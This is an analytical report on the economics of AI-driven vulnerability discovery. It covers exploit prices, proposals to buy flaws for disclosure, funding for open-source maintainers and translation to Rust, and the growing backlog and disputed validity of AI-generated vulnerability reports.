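Both figures in the July 2026 WordPress case, $25 of computing and a reported price of $500,000, are uncertain. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) explains that the search used half of one week's allowance on a $200 subscription. The $25 is therefore a share of a flat fee, and the same work could cost more at OpenAI's usage-based prices. Neither Searchlight nor Infosecurity Magazine named a broker that would pay $500,000. The highest offer from a named broker may be Zerodium's temporary $300,000 in 2021, which SecurityWeek reported. The ratio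 of price to cost falls from 20,000 to 12,000 with that offer, and to 4,000 with Zerodium's usual $100,000.

Even 4,000 is remarkable. The model took about four hours to turn the first flaw into full control of a site. The researcher, Adam Kues, then needed another day to work out what it had done and write a report.

Other tests also show that the cost of a search is falling fast. Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, gave seven publicly available models the code containing a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that no model could find the flaw in May 2026, one found it for $43 in July, and another run took 13 minutes and cost $4 in September. But Xint knew the code contained a flaw, while an attacker also has to pay for searches of code that turns out to be sound.

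A finished exploit takes more work. In October, the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to combine three Chrome flaws into an exploit that could run an attacker's code on Windows. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that this took six days. The $250,000 in the headline equals Google's top bounty for a complete attack on Chrome, whereas Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit in 2024.

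Pesoli and colleagues provide a way to count the rest of the work. Let *G* be the cost of generating suspected flaws, *V* the cost of checking them, and *I* the cost of finding out what an attacker could do with the real ones. If a search produces *N* suspected flaws, a share *s* is real, and a share *e* of those is exploitable, then each exploitable flaw costs

(*G* + *V* + *I*) / (*N* × *s* × *e*).

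Suppose a model suggests 400 flaws for $10,000. A specialist who costs $100 an hour spends three hours checking each one, which adds $120,000. A quarter are real. Assessing whether those 100 can be exploited takes ten hours each, which adds another $100,000, and five can be. Each exploitable flaw therefore costs $46,000 to find. Cutting the price of the model by 90 percent reduces this only to $44,200. If AI also does 90 percent of the specialist's work, as it seems to have done for much of the WordPress search, the cost falls to $4,600.

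After discovering an exploit, the seller still has to make it reliable, keep it working and find a buyer, all without alerting the software maker. The price also depends on how many other people can supply the same exploit. A discovery that cost $25 could earn $500,000 for the first person to sell it, but once thousands of people can run the same search, no seller can credibly promise exclusivity. Competition should then push the price toward the cost of finishing and maintaining the exploit, with little premium for secrecy.

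### Buying flaws in order to publish them

A government could outbid attackers for secret flaws and have the flaws fixed. Stefan Frei and Francisco Artes proposed an international program to do this in 2013, using a price of $150,000 per vulnerability. They argued that buying every flaw would cost little compared with the losses from cybercrime. In a 2014 speech, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, the security researcher Dan Geer proposed that the United States corner the market by offering ten times any competing bid, and then make everything it bought public.

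As with a bounty, buying a flaw that no attacker would have obtained prevents no attacks, so the benefit depends partly on the rediscovery rate, the chance that a second party independently finds a known vulnerability within a given time. Two studies from 2017 give very different rates. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the RAND study that Oyama and colleagues cite, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined more than 200 zero-days and their exploits and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7 percent of a stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a rate of 15 to 20 percent from more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and Android.

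Suppose a government buys 1,000 flaws for $150,000 each, or $150 million in total. Suppose also that a quarter of those who rediscover a flaw are attackers, and that each flaw an attacker finds leads to $5 million in damage.

| Rediscovered within a year | Flaws others would find | Flaws attackers would find | Damage prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 57 | about 14 | $71 million | Loss of $79 million |
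| 20% | 200 | 50 | $250 million | Gain of $100 million |

How long the flaws would otherwise have gone unrepaired matters as much as the rate at which other people find them. If they would have gone unrepaired for five years, other people would find about 25 percent of them at a rate of 5.7 percent a year, and the purchase would prevent about $318 million in damage and pay for itself. Five years is plausible for some of the flaws, because the zero-days in the RAND study survived for an average of nearly seven years.

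Neither rate applies to every purchase. RAND's exploits came from a private research group, which had reason to choose flaws that others would miss, and the study could detect a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that different people reported to the same vendor, so their rate reflects popular software and relatively visible flaws. The exploits that brokers value most may be closer to RAND's. The cPanel case suggests that AI has since raised rediscovery rates, but a few collisions at one firm are too little evidence to estimate the increase.

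The table leaves out finders who would have sold to an attacker. Buying their flaws deprives the attacker of a working tool, whatever the rediscovery rate. The attacker can look for a replacement, and the rate gives a rough idea of how hard that will be. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws at random in the same program. If both teams find 20 of the same flaws, the program has about 500, and fixing the first team's finds removes a fifth of the total. If they share only six, the program has about 1,700, and the fixes remove 6 percent. Geer accepted that his plan makes sense only if vulnerabilities are scarce enough for each repair to matter.

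A buyer who will take every vulnerability also changes what people sell. Google paid an average of $4,175 after raising its bounties in 2024, so a price of $150,000 would be about 36 times as high. The low elasticity for ordinary bugs suggests that most of that increase could go to people who would have reported their flaws anyway. Public catalogs gained about 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2024, and buying that many at $150,000 each would cost $6 billion a year. Geer's rule of paying ten times any rival bid could mean spending $70 million to beat one of Crowdfense's iPhone offers, and it would give sellers a reason to invent rival bids.

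A dishonest seller might also sell to a broker first and to the government afterward. The broker's staged payments discourage this somewhat, because under a $500,000 contract like Williams's, the seller could lose the last $200,000 when the government published the flaw. Frei and Artes's $150,000 would not make up for that, but Geer's offer easily would.

AI weakens the case for buying every exploit, even if it raises the rediscovery rate. Removing a flaw is worth more when other people are likely to find it, but then the government can probably find it too. Paying $150,000 for something a model can find for $43 would be wasteful. A public buyer would do better to run its own searches and buy only the exploits they miss.

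Karthik Kannan and Rahul Telang raised a different objection in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again* (2005). They studied private firms that buy vulnerabilities and warn only paying clients. Such a firm gains if attackers learn of the flaw, because attacks on everyone else make its warnings more valuable. In their model, an unregulated market of such firms almost always does worse than a public body that collects unpaid reports and warns everyone. Preventing leaks improves the result, and a publicly funded buyer always does better than the private market.

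Their argument therefore counts against selling early warnings and in favor of a public buyer. The incentive they describe still exists. Searchlight Cyber told its customers how to protect themselves from the WordPress flaw two days before the patch came out, and a leak in those two days would have made its service look even more valuable. Nothing suggests that the firm leaked anything, and it withheld the technical details from the public until others had reproduced the attack.

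Governments also have a conflict of interest, because they are the brokers' main customers. A leaked US budget for 2013, published by the *Washington Post*, set aside $25.1 million for the National Security Agency to buy software vulnerabilities in secret. If the government also bought flaws to publish them, it would be bidding against its own intelligence agencies, which would have a reason to ask for publication to be delayed. A buyout program would need a fixed deadline for telling the software maker about a flaw, enforced by an office that does not itself use exploits.

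## Paying for security in open-source software

Bounties and exploit purchases pay people for finding flaws. When a flaw is in open-source software, a maintainer still has to fix it, often without pay from any of the companies that use the code. Since 2014, companies, governments and foundations have tried to pay for more of this work.

### Why users pay too little

Open-source code is close to a textbook public good, because one person's use of a library doesn't leave less for others and the license lets anyone copy it. Maintainers' time fits the definition less well, because an hour spent on one user's problem can't be spent on another's. Maintainers can also reserve some services, such as priority support, for paying customers.

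Under the Samuelson condition, society should keep buying a public good until the total amount that all users would give up for one more unit equals the cost of that unit. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis.

Suppose 10,000 companies use a library, and a week of expert review costs $5,000. Week *h* of review saves each company $50/*h*, so the first week saves $50 and the second $25. The hundredth week saves each company 50 cents, or $5,000 in total, which equals its cost, so 100 weeks is the right amount. No company acting alone will buy even the first week, because it would pay $5,000 to save $50.

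The rule assumes that taxation itself does not harm the economy. If raising a dollar in taxes costs the economy $1.25, a week of review really costs $6,250, and the right amount of review falls to 80 weeks.

### What the code is worth

The best-known estimates of open-source software's value come from a 2024 paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, which the Linux Foundation sponsored. They counted the lines of code in widely used packages and used COCOMO II, a standard software cost formula, to estimate the labor needed to write them. With its usual settings, a program of *L* thousand lines takes 2.94 × *L*^1.1 months of one person's work, so 100,000 lines take about 466 months. They then priced the labor at programmers' wages and used data on which packages companies rely on.

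According to Nagle's summary of the results, quoted in Open Path's *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software*, rewriting all the open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to rewrite each package it uses, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, and companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

The $8.8 trillion estimate is a poor guide to a security budget. It overstates what companies would spend if open-source software didn't exist, because many would share the cost of a replacement, buy a commercial product or do without. It also doesn't measure the value of another dollar spent on security, which the Samuelson condition requires. That value could be small even for a library worth billions, if the library is already secure enough.

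heise online's *Harvard study* reports that about 5 percent of developers account for 93 percent of the replacement cost of open-source software and 96 percent of its value to users. A funder can therefore support most of the valuable code by paying relatively few people, although those people probably also receive many of the vulnerability reports.

### When one gift replaces another

Large companies give money to open-source projects, and a new gift from someone else may lead them to give less. In Varian's model of free riding, an hour of donated work can lead a contributor to work one hour less. In *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986), donors divide a limited budget between a public good and their own needs, and the effect of a gift also depends on who pays for it.

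Suppose two companies each have $300,000 to split between securing their own systems and securing a shared library. Each company's benefit equals its spending on its own systems multiplied by both companies' total spending on the library. A company does best by giving until the money it has left equals the library's total, so each gives $100,000 and the library receives $200,000. At that point, another dollar for the library is worth $1 to each company, or $2 in total, so they are giving too little. The library would receive $300,000 under the Samuelson condition, which requires that another dollar for the library be worth $1 to the two companies combined.

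| What changes | Each company's contribution | Library's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| The government taxes each company $50,000 and gives the money to the library | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| An outsider gives $90,000 | $70,000 | $230,000 |
| The government refunds half of every contribution and taxes both companies equally to pay for it | $120,000 before the refund | $240,000 |

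The tax-funded grant adds nothing to total funding because each company cuts its gift by exactly the amount of its tax. The outsider's gift increases total funding by one-third of its value, because the other two-thirds replaces money the companies would have given.

The refund works even though the same two companies pay for it through their taxes. Giving a dollar costs a company 50 cents after the refund, plus 25 cents for its share of the tax, so it gets a dollar's worth of shared security for 75 cents. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, proved that raising such a subsidy always increases the total under ordinary assumptions about preferences. They also showed that if the government instead fixes each company's tax in advance and puts any money left over into the library, the companies can cancel out a small subsidy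 too.

Tax-funded support fully displaces private gifts only if the people who pay the tax were already giving at least that much. Most users of open-source software give nothing. In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of later work on the 1986 model, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) cite a result that only the richest members of a large group contribute. A fund that draws on general taxation, like Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, takes most of its money from people who had no gifts to cut. The large technology companies could still cut theirs in response.

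Companies also have reasons to keep contributing to open-source security when it is subsidized. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) explain that subsidies only partly displace private contributions when donors value the act of giving or benefit more from their own contribution than from someone else's. Companies get publicity from their gifts, and they can direct money or engineers to the projects they use most.

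The public record of company gifts shows little sign of displacement. Alpha-Omega started in February 2022 with $5 million from Google and Microsoft. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in new grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google and Microsoft were still giving after others joined, and AWS, another early donor, gave an additional $2.5 million.

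This evidence is weak, however, because all seven donors faced the same surge in AI-generated vulnerability reports, which gave each a reason to give more whatever the others did. A company could also have its own engineers spend less time on shared code, and its announcements would not reveal that.

Announcements may also count the same gift twice. Three weeks after the $12.5 million was announced, Anthropic announced a $2.5 million gift to the same two organizations as part of Project Glasswing. This may well be part of the original $12.5 million. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and DeepMind to Google, so the seven donors come from five corporate groups, and five gifts of $2.5 million would make exactly $12.5 million.

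### What each funder buys

Funders can pay for finding flaws, for maintainers' time, or for changes that prevent flaws from recurring. Most programs combine these:

| Program | Money | Main purpose | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative, from 2014 | About $3.9 million pledged over three years | Developers' time and audits | Full-time developers for OpenSSL |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, from 2022 | More than €23 million by late 2024 | Maintenance work under contract | About 60 projects funded |
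| Alpha-Omega, from 2022 | More than $20 million by March 2026 | Security staff and audits | More than 70 grants |
| Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), 2025 | $5.8 million for 14 projects | Audits and security improvements | More than 60 audits and other engagements, 52 vulnerabilities fixed |
| Anthropic's gifts, 2026 | $4 million | Support for open-source foundations | Not reported separately |
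| OpenAI's open-source support, 2026 | $17 million in credits and direct support | Expert review, patches and AI access | 472 patches accepted through Patch the Planet |

The rows overlap. Alpha-Omega works within OpenSSF, and part of Anthropic's gift went to both.

Technology companies set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative in response to Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* cites estimates that OpenSSL had five core developers at the time, that the flaw affected at least half a million servers, and that the cleanup cost at least $500 million. The companies pledged less than 1 percent of that amount to the initiative.

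Audits are the simplest security work to fund. The nonprofit OSTIF (2026), which hires security firms to examine open-source projects, spent $2.8 million on audits and their administration in 2025, including work on fixes. This was 87 percent of its audit program's budget. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 52 repaired vulnerabilities, six threat models, which describe likely attacks on a project, and five automated testing systems. The $5.8 million spent on this work comes to more than $110,000 per vulnerability, but that overstates the cost of a repair because the money also paid for the threat models and testing systems. A funder that judged grants by cost per vulnerability would favor quick searches over testing systems that can catch flaws for years.

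Patch the Planet, which OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched in June 2026, supplies the labor that most AI programs leave out. Participating projects get a week of a security engineer's time, six months of ChatGPT Pro and some access to OpenAI's security tools. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers first ask maintainers where they need help, then triage findings before reporting them and write patches.

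*OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* reports that 25 engineers, about a fifth of Trail of Bits' workforce, took part in a five-day opening sprint. In the program's first week, 19 projects accepted 37 of the 64 patches the engineers had proposed publicly, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). That is one accepted patch for every 3.4 days of an engineer's work. The true rate was better, because this count leaves out confidential repairs and patches accepted later.

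The program has since grown to 72 codebases. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* reports 472 accepted patches for 2,055 reported issues, or 23 percent, up from 17 percent in an earlier count by OpenAI. Trail of Bits had not yet written patches for two-thirds of the issues, so even a program designed around repairs finds flaws faster than it fixes them. The cost per patch can't be calculated from OpenAI's $17 million, because that sum also covers work with other partners.

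Some of the program's least expensive work may have the longest-lasting benefits. The engineers set up an automatic check of python.org's build and release scripts and fixed everything it flagged. They also found that AI models produced far fewer false reports when a project had security documentation explaining what counts as a vulnerability. A maintainer can write this document once, and anyone who searches the code later can use it.

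### Paying for maintainers' time

Maintainers disagree about whether free AI helps them. Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, argues that cost is the main obstacle. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) says free access is the only way to get maintainers to widely adopt the best AI security tools. He adds that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer who had been skeptical, now considers some AI-written patches "pretty good".

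Anthropic gave $1.5 million of its $4 million in donations to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used projects. In *Project Glasswing and the ASF*, Rusackas reports that some members were grateful for the money and the free tools, while others objected that maintainers who already work nights and weekends without pay would have to check and fix a large number of findings they had not asked for. Rusackas thinks open-source projects should use the technology anyway, but wants any repair effort to include support for maintainers.

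Funders could decide how much cash should accompany credits by estimating the repair work the credits create. Suppose it takes $1,000 in credits to find a real flaw, and a maintainer needs eight hours to fix it. At $75 an hour, each dollar of credits creates 60 cents' worth of work. On these hypothetical figures, Anthropic's $4 million would cover repairs from about $6.7 million in credits. Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits, though companies with paid staff will use much of that on their own code.

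In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Kroah-Hartman says that grants alone won't solve the problem AI tools are causing for open-source security teams. He wants people to help maintainers sort and process the reports. The maintainers whose comments Trail of Bits published also valued this kind of help. One called it "quite a joy" to hand off triage and patch preparation to an experienced cryptography reviewer. Another said that Patch the Planet's reports were better than any others the project had received that year. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they show what satisfied participants liked but not how many participants were satisfied. Even in these comments, one maintainer expected to need a while to get through all the findings.

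Good vulnerability reports can be enough help for a project with active maintainers. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws to aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, and its maintainers wrote and applied eight fixes within hours. A funder could therefore ask what a project lacks before offering it a standard package of support.

Paying maintainers directly could backfire if it weakens their other reasons for doing the work. The best evidence comes from GitHub Sponsors, which has let individuals and companies pay developers since 2019. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 15,000 developers who had signed up to receive money with about 87,000 who had not. After the program started, the developers who signed up increased their output by more than 50 percent relative to the others. Once developers received money, however,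 they started fewer new projects and did less community work, though they wrote code as often as before. The amount they received made no clear difference.

In *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, Medappa, Tunc and Li (2023) found that sponsorship increased maintenance work, such as reviewing other people's changes, but did not affect the creation of new code. Sponsored developers also answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a public help site. The two studies measure community work differently, but both suggest that money moves developers away from some unpaid activities and toward maintaining existing code. This is mostly good news for security funders, because reviewing changes helps projects catch flaws.

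Neither study shows what a salary would do. Many sponsorships are small, and by 2022 fewer than 40 percent of the roughly 9,000 developers in another sample had received anything. A few developers earn a living from sponsorships. Caleb Porzio, quoted in eCommerceNews Australia, was able to quit his job and work on his projects full time. Sponsors tend to reward well-known developers, so a fund that wants to support an obscure but widely used library has to look for it.

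### Operation Patchlight

Brundage proposes spending $2.4 billion, far more than any existing program does. Nonprofits would receive $1.4 billion to find and fix flaws in open-source code, rising from $100 million in the rest of 2025 to $300 million in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027. The other $1 billion would go to companies and nonprofits that build AI tools for the operators of critical infrastructure. For five years, AI developers would also provide at least $1 billion a year in free or discounted AI.

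Actual funding has been much smaller than Brundage proposed. The grants the Linux Foundation announced in March 2026 equal about 4 percent of the amount proposed for that year. Only OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak commitment is on the scale of the proposal, and most or all of it consists of access to AI.

The plan would pay for itself if it reduced the cost of cyber incidents in American health care by only a little over 5 percent. Its public cost averages $800 million a year, and Brundage puts the cost of those incidents at over $15 billion in 2023. But he does not estimate how many attacks the plan would prevent, and many break-ins do not depend on flaws in open-source code. Brundage notes that many result from a failure to adopt basic protections such as a second login step.

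Finding enough people is a more practical difficulty. At $300,000 per engineer, $1 billion would pay for about 3,300 engineers for a year, or 27 times Trail of Bits' workforce. Brundage expects the money to attract new talent, and AI lets each engineer do more. But tripling the budget in one year could mostly raise the pay of specialists who already do this work.

Brundage wrote the plan when finding flaws was still expensive. It would fund AI use, selecting important code, inspecting flaws and patches, and outreach to maintainers, but it does not mention paying maintainers for their time. Now that models find flaws cheaply, moving some of the search budget to maintainers would probably achieve more. The case for the plan's second part, which would fund tools that adapt an operator's software to new patches, has grown stronger because those tools would speed up installation.

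Brundage warns that half-measures would make little difference in a rapidly changing software market, but he also says the plan can work at different funding levels. The existing programs support the second view. A few million dollars has paid for audits and for repairs that protect everyone who installs them, so a government could start with a smaller budget and expand whatever works.

### The Great Refactor

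Rewriting a program in another language can remove a whole type of flaw. Languages such as C let a program read or write memory outside the space set aside for a task. Attackers can exploit these mistakes, which include the Heartbleed bug, to steal data or take control. Rust, a memory-safe language, checks for most of them before the program runs. Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate that memory errors cause about 70 percent of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code.

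Small grants have already paid for some replacements. In 2026, the philanthropist Craig Newmark gave $100,000 to the nonprofit behind Prossimo, a project that promotes memory-safe software, in his fourth consecutive year of support. *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) describes how operating systems have begun to adopt Prossimo's version of sudo, a program that controls administrator rights on Linux. Users get a replacement without choosing it once it becomes the default.

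Bradley and Sastry want to use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust by 2030. A temporary nonprofit would spend $98 million over five years, or about a dollar per line. Of that, $70 million would go to staff and only $5 million to AI. Unlike Patchlight, the plan explicitly budgets for maintainers, with $10 million in grants for some of the affected projects.

The estimated savings of $2 billion are based on the assumptions that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability causes $4.8 million in damage, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Removing a memory flaw therefore saves $24,000 in expected damage and $3,000 in repairs. To save $2 billion, the translation would have to remove about 74,000 memory flaws. If these make up 70 percent of all vulnerabilities, the code must contain roughly one vulnerability for every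 950 lines.

The assumed density of memory flaws is uncertain, but the project would break even after removing about 3,600 of them, a twentieth of the number that density implies. If the code had only a third as many flaws as assumed, half of its users adopted the new versions, and attackers made up for half of their losses by using other methods, the savings would still be about $167 million.

It is more doubtful that the nonprofit can do the work for $98 million. The budget includes 15 engineers to check the translations. Working 250 days a year for five years, each would have to approve about 5,300 lines a day, far too many to read carefully. The plan therefore depends on automated tests to show that the old and new programs behave the same way, and Bradley and Sastry concede that existing tests may not be enough.

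AI is quickly getting better at translating code. daily.dev's *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software* puts the limit for reliable translation with human oversight at about 5,000 lines, but newer models can probably handle more. The same source also reports that the project still had to raise its $100 million. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding better translation tools. One university team received $5 million, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025).

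Two alternatives could make a full translation less worthwhile. Android reduced memory flaws from 76 to 24 percent of its vulnerabilities in six years, mainly by writing new code in safe languages while leaving most of the old code alone. This works less well for a small library that gets little new code. The other alternative is to use AI to repair the flaws in the original C. At $3,000 each, fixing 74,000 flaws would cost $222 million, more than twice the translation budget. If AI cut the price to $1,000, repairs would cost $74 million, less than translation, but programmers could still add new memory errors.

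## Why many reported vulnerabilities stay unpatched

AI can now find flaws in open-source code cheaply, but somebody still has to check each finding, write a fix, review it and release it. Every user then has to install it. Anthropic had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects by May 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, and it publishes a count of how many findings get through these steps.

### A growing backlog

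The first figures, in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), show that by May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. By November 2, it had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and patched 629 of the flaws (Anthropic, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still cited the November 2 totals on November 30.

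| | May 22 | November 2 | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 | 3 |

At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 flaws would take about three and three-quarter years if Anthropic sent no more reports. Because it keeps sending them, the backlog grows by about 18 flaws a day.

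The true backlog is probably smaller. Maintainers sometimes release a fix without a public advisory, and Anthropic learns of it only by scanning the code with Claude. Some reports also need no patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before any outside firm had checked them, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all its findings.

The May and November figures are not fully comparable either. In May, the dashboard described findings from Mythos Preview, while the November figures also include findings from other Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the November report total was lower than October's because Anthropic had found that many reports duplicated its other findings. Maintainers had therefore received more than 5,087 reports.

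Lack of time explains only part of the backlog. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and many of the November reports were newer than that. But the 1,596 reports from before May 22 were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 60 percent would still have no known patch.

Maintainers seem to fix the worst flaws first. By late May, they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical (14 percent), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2 percent). The number of open reports therefore overstates the danger. Anthropic also said in May that severe flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average leaves out the flaws that are still unpatched.

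Patches have not increased as fast as reports. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patches on the dashboard in early September, which implies about three a day before then and nearly four a day afterward. In that later period, the number of reports in Anthropic's public ledger of findings more than doubled, from about 2,300 to 5,100. Some patches for the newer reports may still be on the way, but the figures suggest that maintainers were already working near their limit.

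### What an accepted fix costs

The cost model of Pesoli and colleagues, which gave the cost of finding an exploitable flaw, has a second version for defenders. It keeps *G* and *V*, the costs of generating and checking suspected flaws. It adds *R*, the cost of packaging the real flaws with tests and proposed patches, and *T*, the cost of the maintainers' work in setting priorities, reviewing the patches and releasing them. If a search produces *N* reports and a share *s* is real, each accepted fix costs

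(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *s*).

False reports raise the cost of checking, while packaging and review costs depend only on the number of real flaws.

In an early search of the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Nobody has published the costs, so Pesoli and colleagues used ranges of $5,000 to $20,000 for the search and half an hour to two hours of checking per report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Suppose the search cost $10,000, each report took an hour to check, and each real flaw took six hours to package and ten to review and release, with all of this work costing $150 an hour.

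| Stage | Cost | Cost per accepted fix if this stage becomes half as expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 112 reports | $10,000 | $3,391 |
| Checking 112 reports | $16,800 | $3,236 |
| Packaging 22 fixes | $19,800 | $3,168 |
| Reviewing and releasing 22 fixes | $33,000 | $2,868 |

The total is $79,600, or $3,618 per fix. Halving the cost of discovery would reduce this by only 6 percent, and making discovery free would reduce it by less than 13 percent.

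Cheaper discovery can make the average fix more expensive. Suppose the price of searching halves and the funder spends the same $10,000 on twice as many reports. The easiest flaws have already been found, so only 11 of the second 112 reports describe real flaws. The project gets 33 fixes at an average of $3,721 each, and its reviewers need 330 hours instead of 220.

Maintainers with only 220 hours can finish all 22 fixes if outside engineers do the checking and packaging. If they receive 112 raw reports and do everything themselves, each fix takes about 21 hours and they finish ten. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want whoever runs the search to pay for checking and packaging too, and would judge such programs by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour.

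According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found over 29,000 suspected flaws by October 8 but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Its new service, OSS Scanner, searches a project's code for free and sends the findings to the maintainers without human review. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck by leaving the checking to maintainers. Projects choose to join, and the reports include demonstrations of the flaws and often patches, so a project with time to spare can benefit, though one that is already behind probably cannot.

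### Volunteers and firms

Organizations with paid security teams have fixed flaws much faster. Firefox 150 alone included Mozilla's fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. That is almost three times the number of patches Anthropic knew of in May across all 281 projects. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

Firefox is also open source, so the license does not explain the difference. Mozilla ran the model inside its existing testing system, which created test cases, removed duplicates, tracked bugs and checked patches. Mozilla's staff could then put the fixes into the next release. They fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, including bugs from sources other than the model.

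Companies working on private code report similar speed. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. That is about 30 times the rate on Anthropic's open-source dashboard. Anthropic says much of the gap exists because these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

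The comparison is somewhat biased in the companies' favor. Anthropic did not publish how many customers took part, how many flaws they had found or how serious the flaws were. A company can also skip much of the work an open-source project has to do, such as agreeing on a publication date with an outside finder, writing a public advisory and checking that a fix won't break thousands of unknown users' programs.

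*curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the work of handling security reports for curl, which was receiving more than one a day by May. For each real flaw, the team verified the claim, judged its importance, wrote a patch, worked out which versions were affected, drafted an advisory and discussed it all with the finder. Stenberg, who works on curl full time, spent almost all day on these reports and worried about the team's health. He asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts so the project could pay more developers, though he did not expect much to change.

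Outside help can narrow the gap if it includes people. The security firm Aisle used AI tools on curl for about a year, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual has found in the project. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the firm's skilled staff as well as its accurate findings. Aisle's employees also wrote several dozen changes to curl's code.

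### The dispute over validity

Another possible explanation is that many of the reported flaws aren't worth patching. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

Anthropic withholds the details of unpatched flaws because attackers could use them. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm that it has not changed the record. Outsiders cannot tell from the fingerprint whether the flaw was real or serious.

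Anthropic's evidence on whether Mythos Preview's findings are valid comes from firms it pays to check them. By May, the firms or Anthropic had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 percent valid and confirmed 62.4 percent as high or critical. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and judged 94.2 percent valid.

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, doubts these figures. Its researcher Patrick Garrity examined flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severely. Maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56 percent of Claude's high or critical ratings. That is close to Anthropic's own figure of 62.4 percent, and by either figure Claude often exaggerates severity.

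VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed in November, along with about 1,650 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Garrity argues that these figures are hard to reconcile with a 94.2 percent success rate.

The duplicates are weak evidence against the share of reports counted as valid, because Anthropic counts a real flaw as valid even if someone has already reported it. It also counts real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, such as those in code that attackers normally can't reach. Duplicates still waste maintainers' time, so the valid share overstates how useful the program is.

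The figure of 217 fixes also seems too low. The ledger and the dashboard show almost the same number of reports sent by Anthropic, but the dashboard counts 412 more patches. VulnCheck itself has attributed 442 entries in the public vulnerability catalog to Anthropic, and such entries usually appear once a fix exists. Poireault (2026) asked Anthropic about the critique for *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* but had no response by publication.

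VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. Pesoli and colleagues cite a VulnCheck estimate that, by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1 percent of the vulnerabilities published that year. At that rate, attackers would have exploited four or five of the 442. The difference could easily be chance, so the low count doesn't show that these flaws are unusually harmless.

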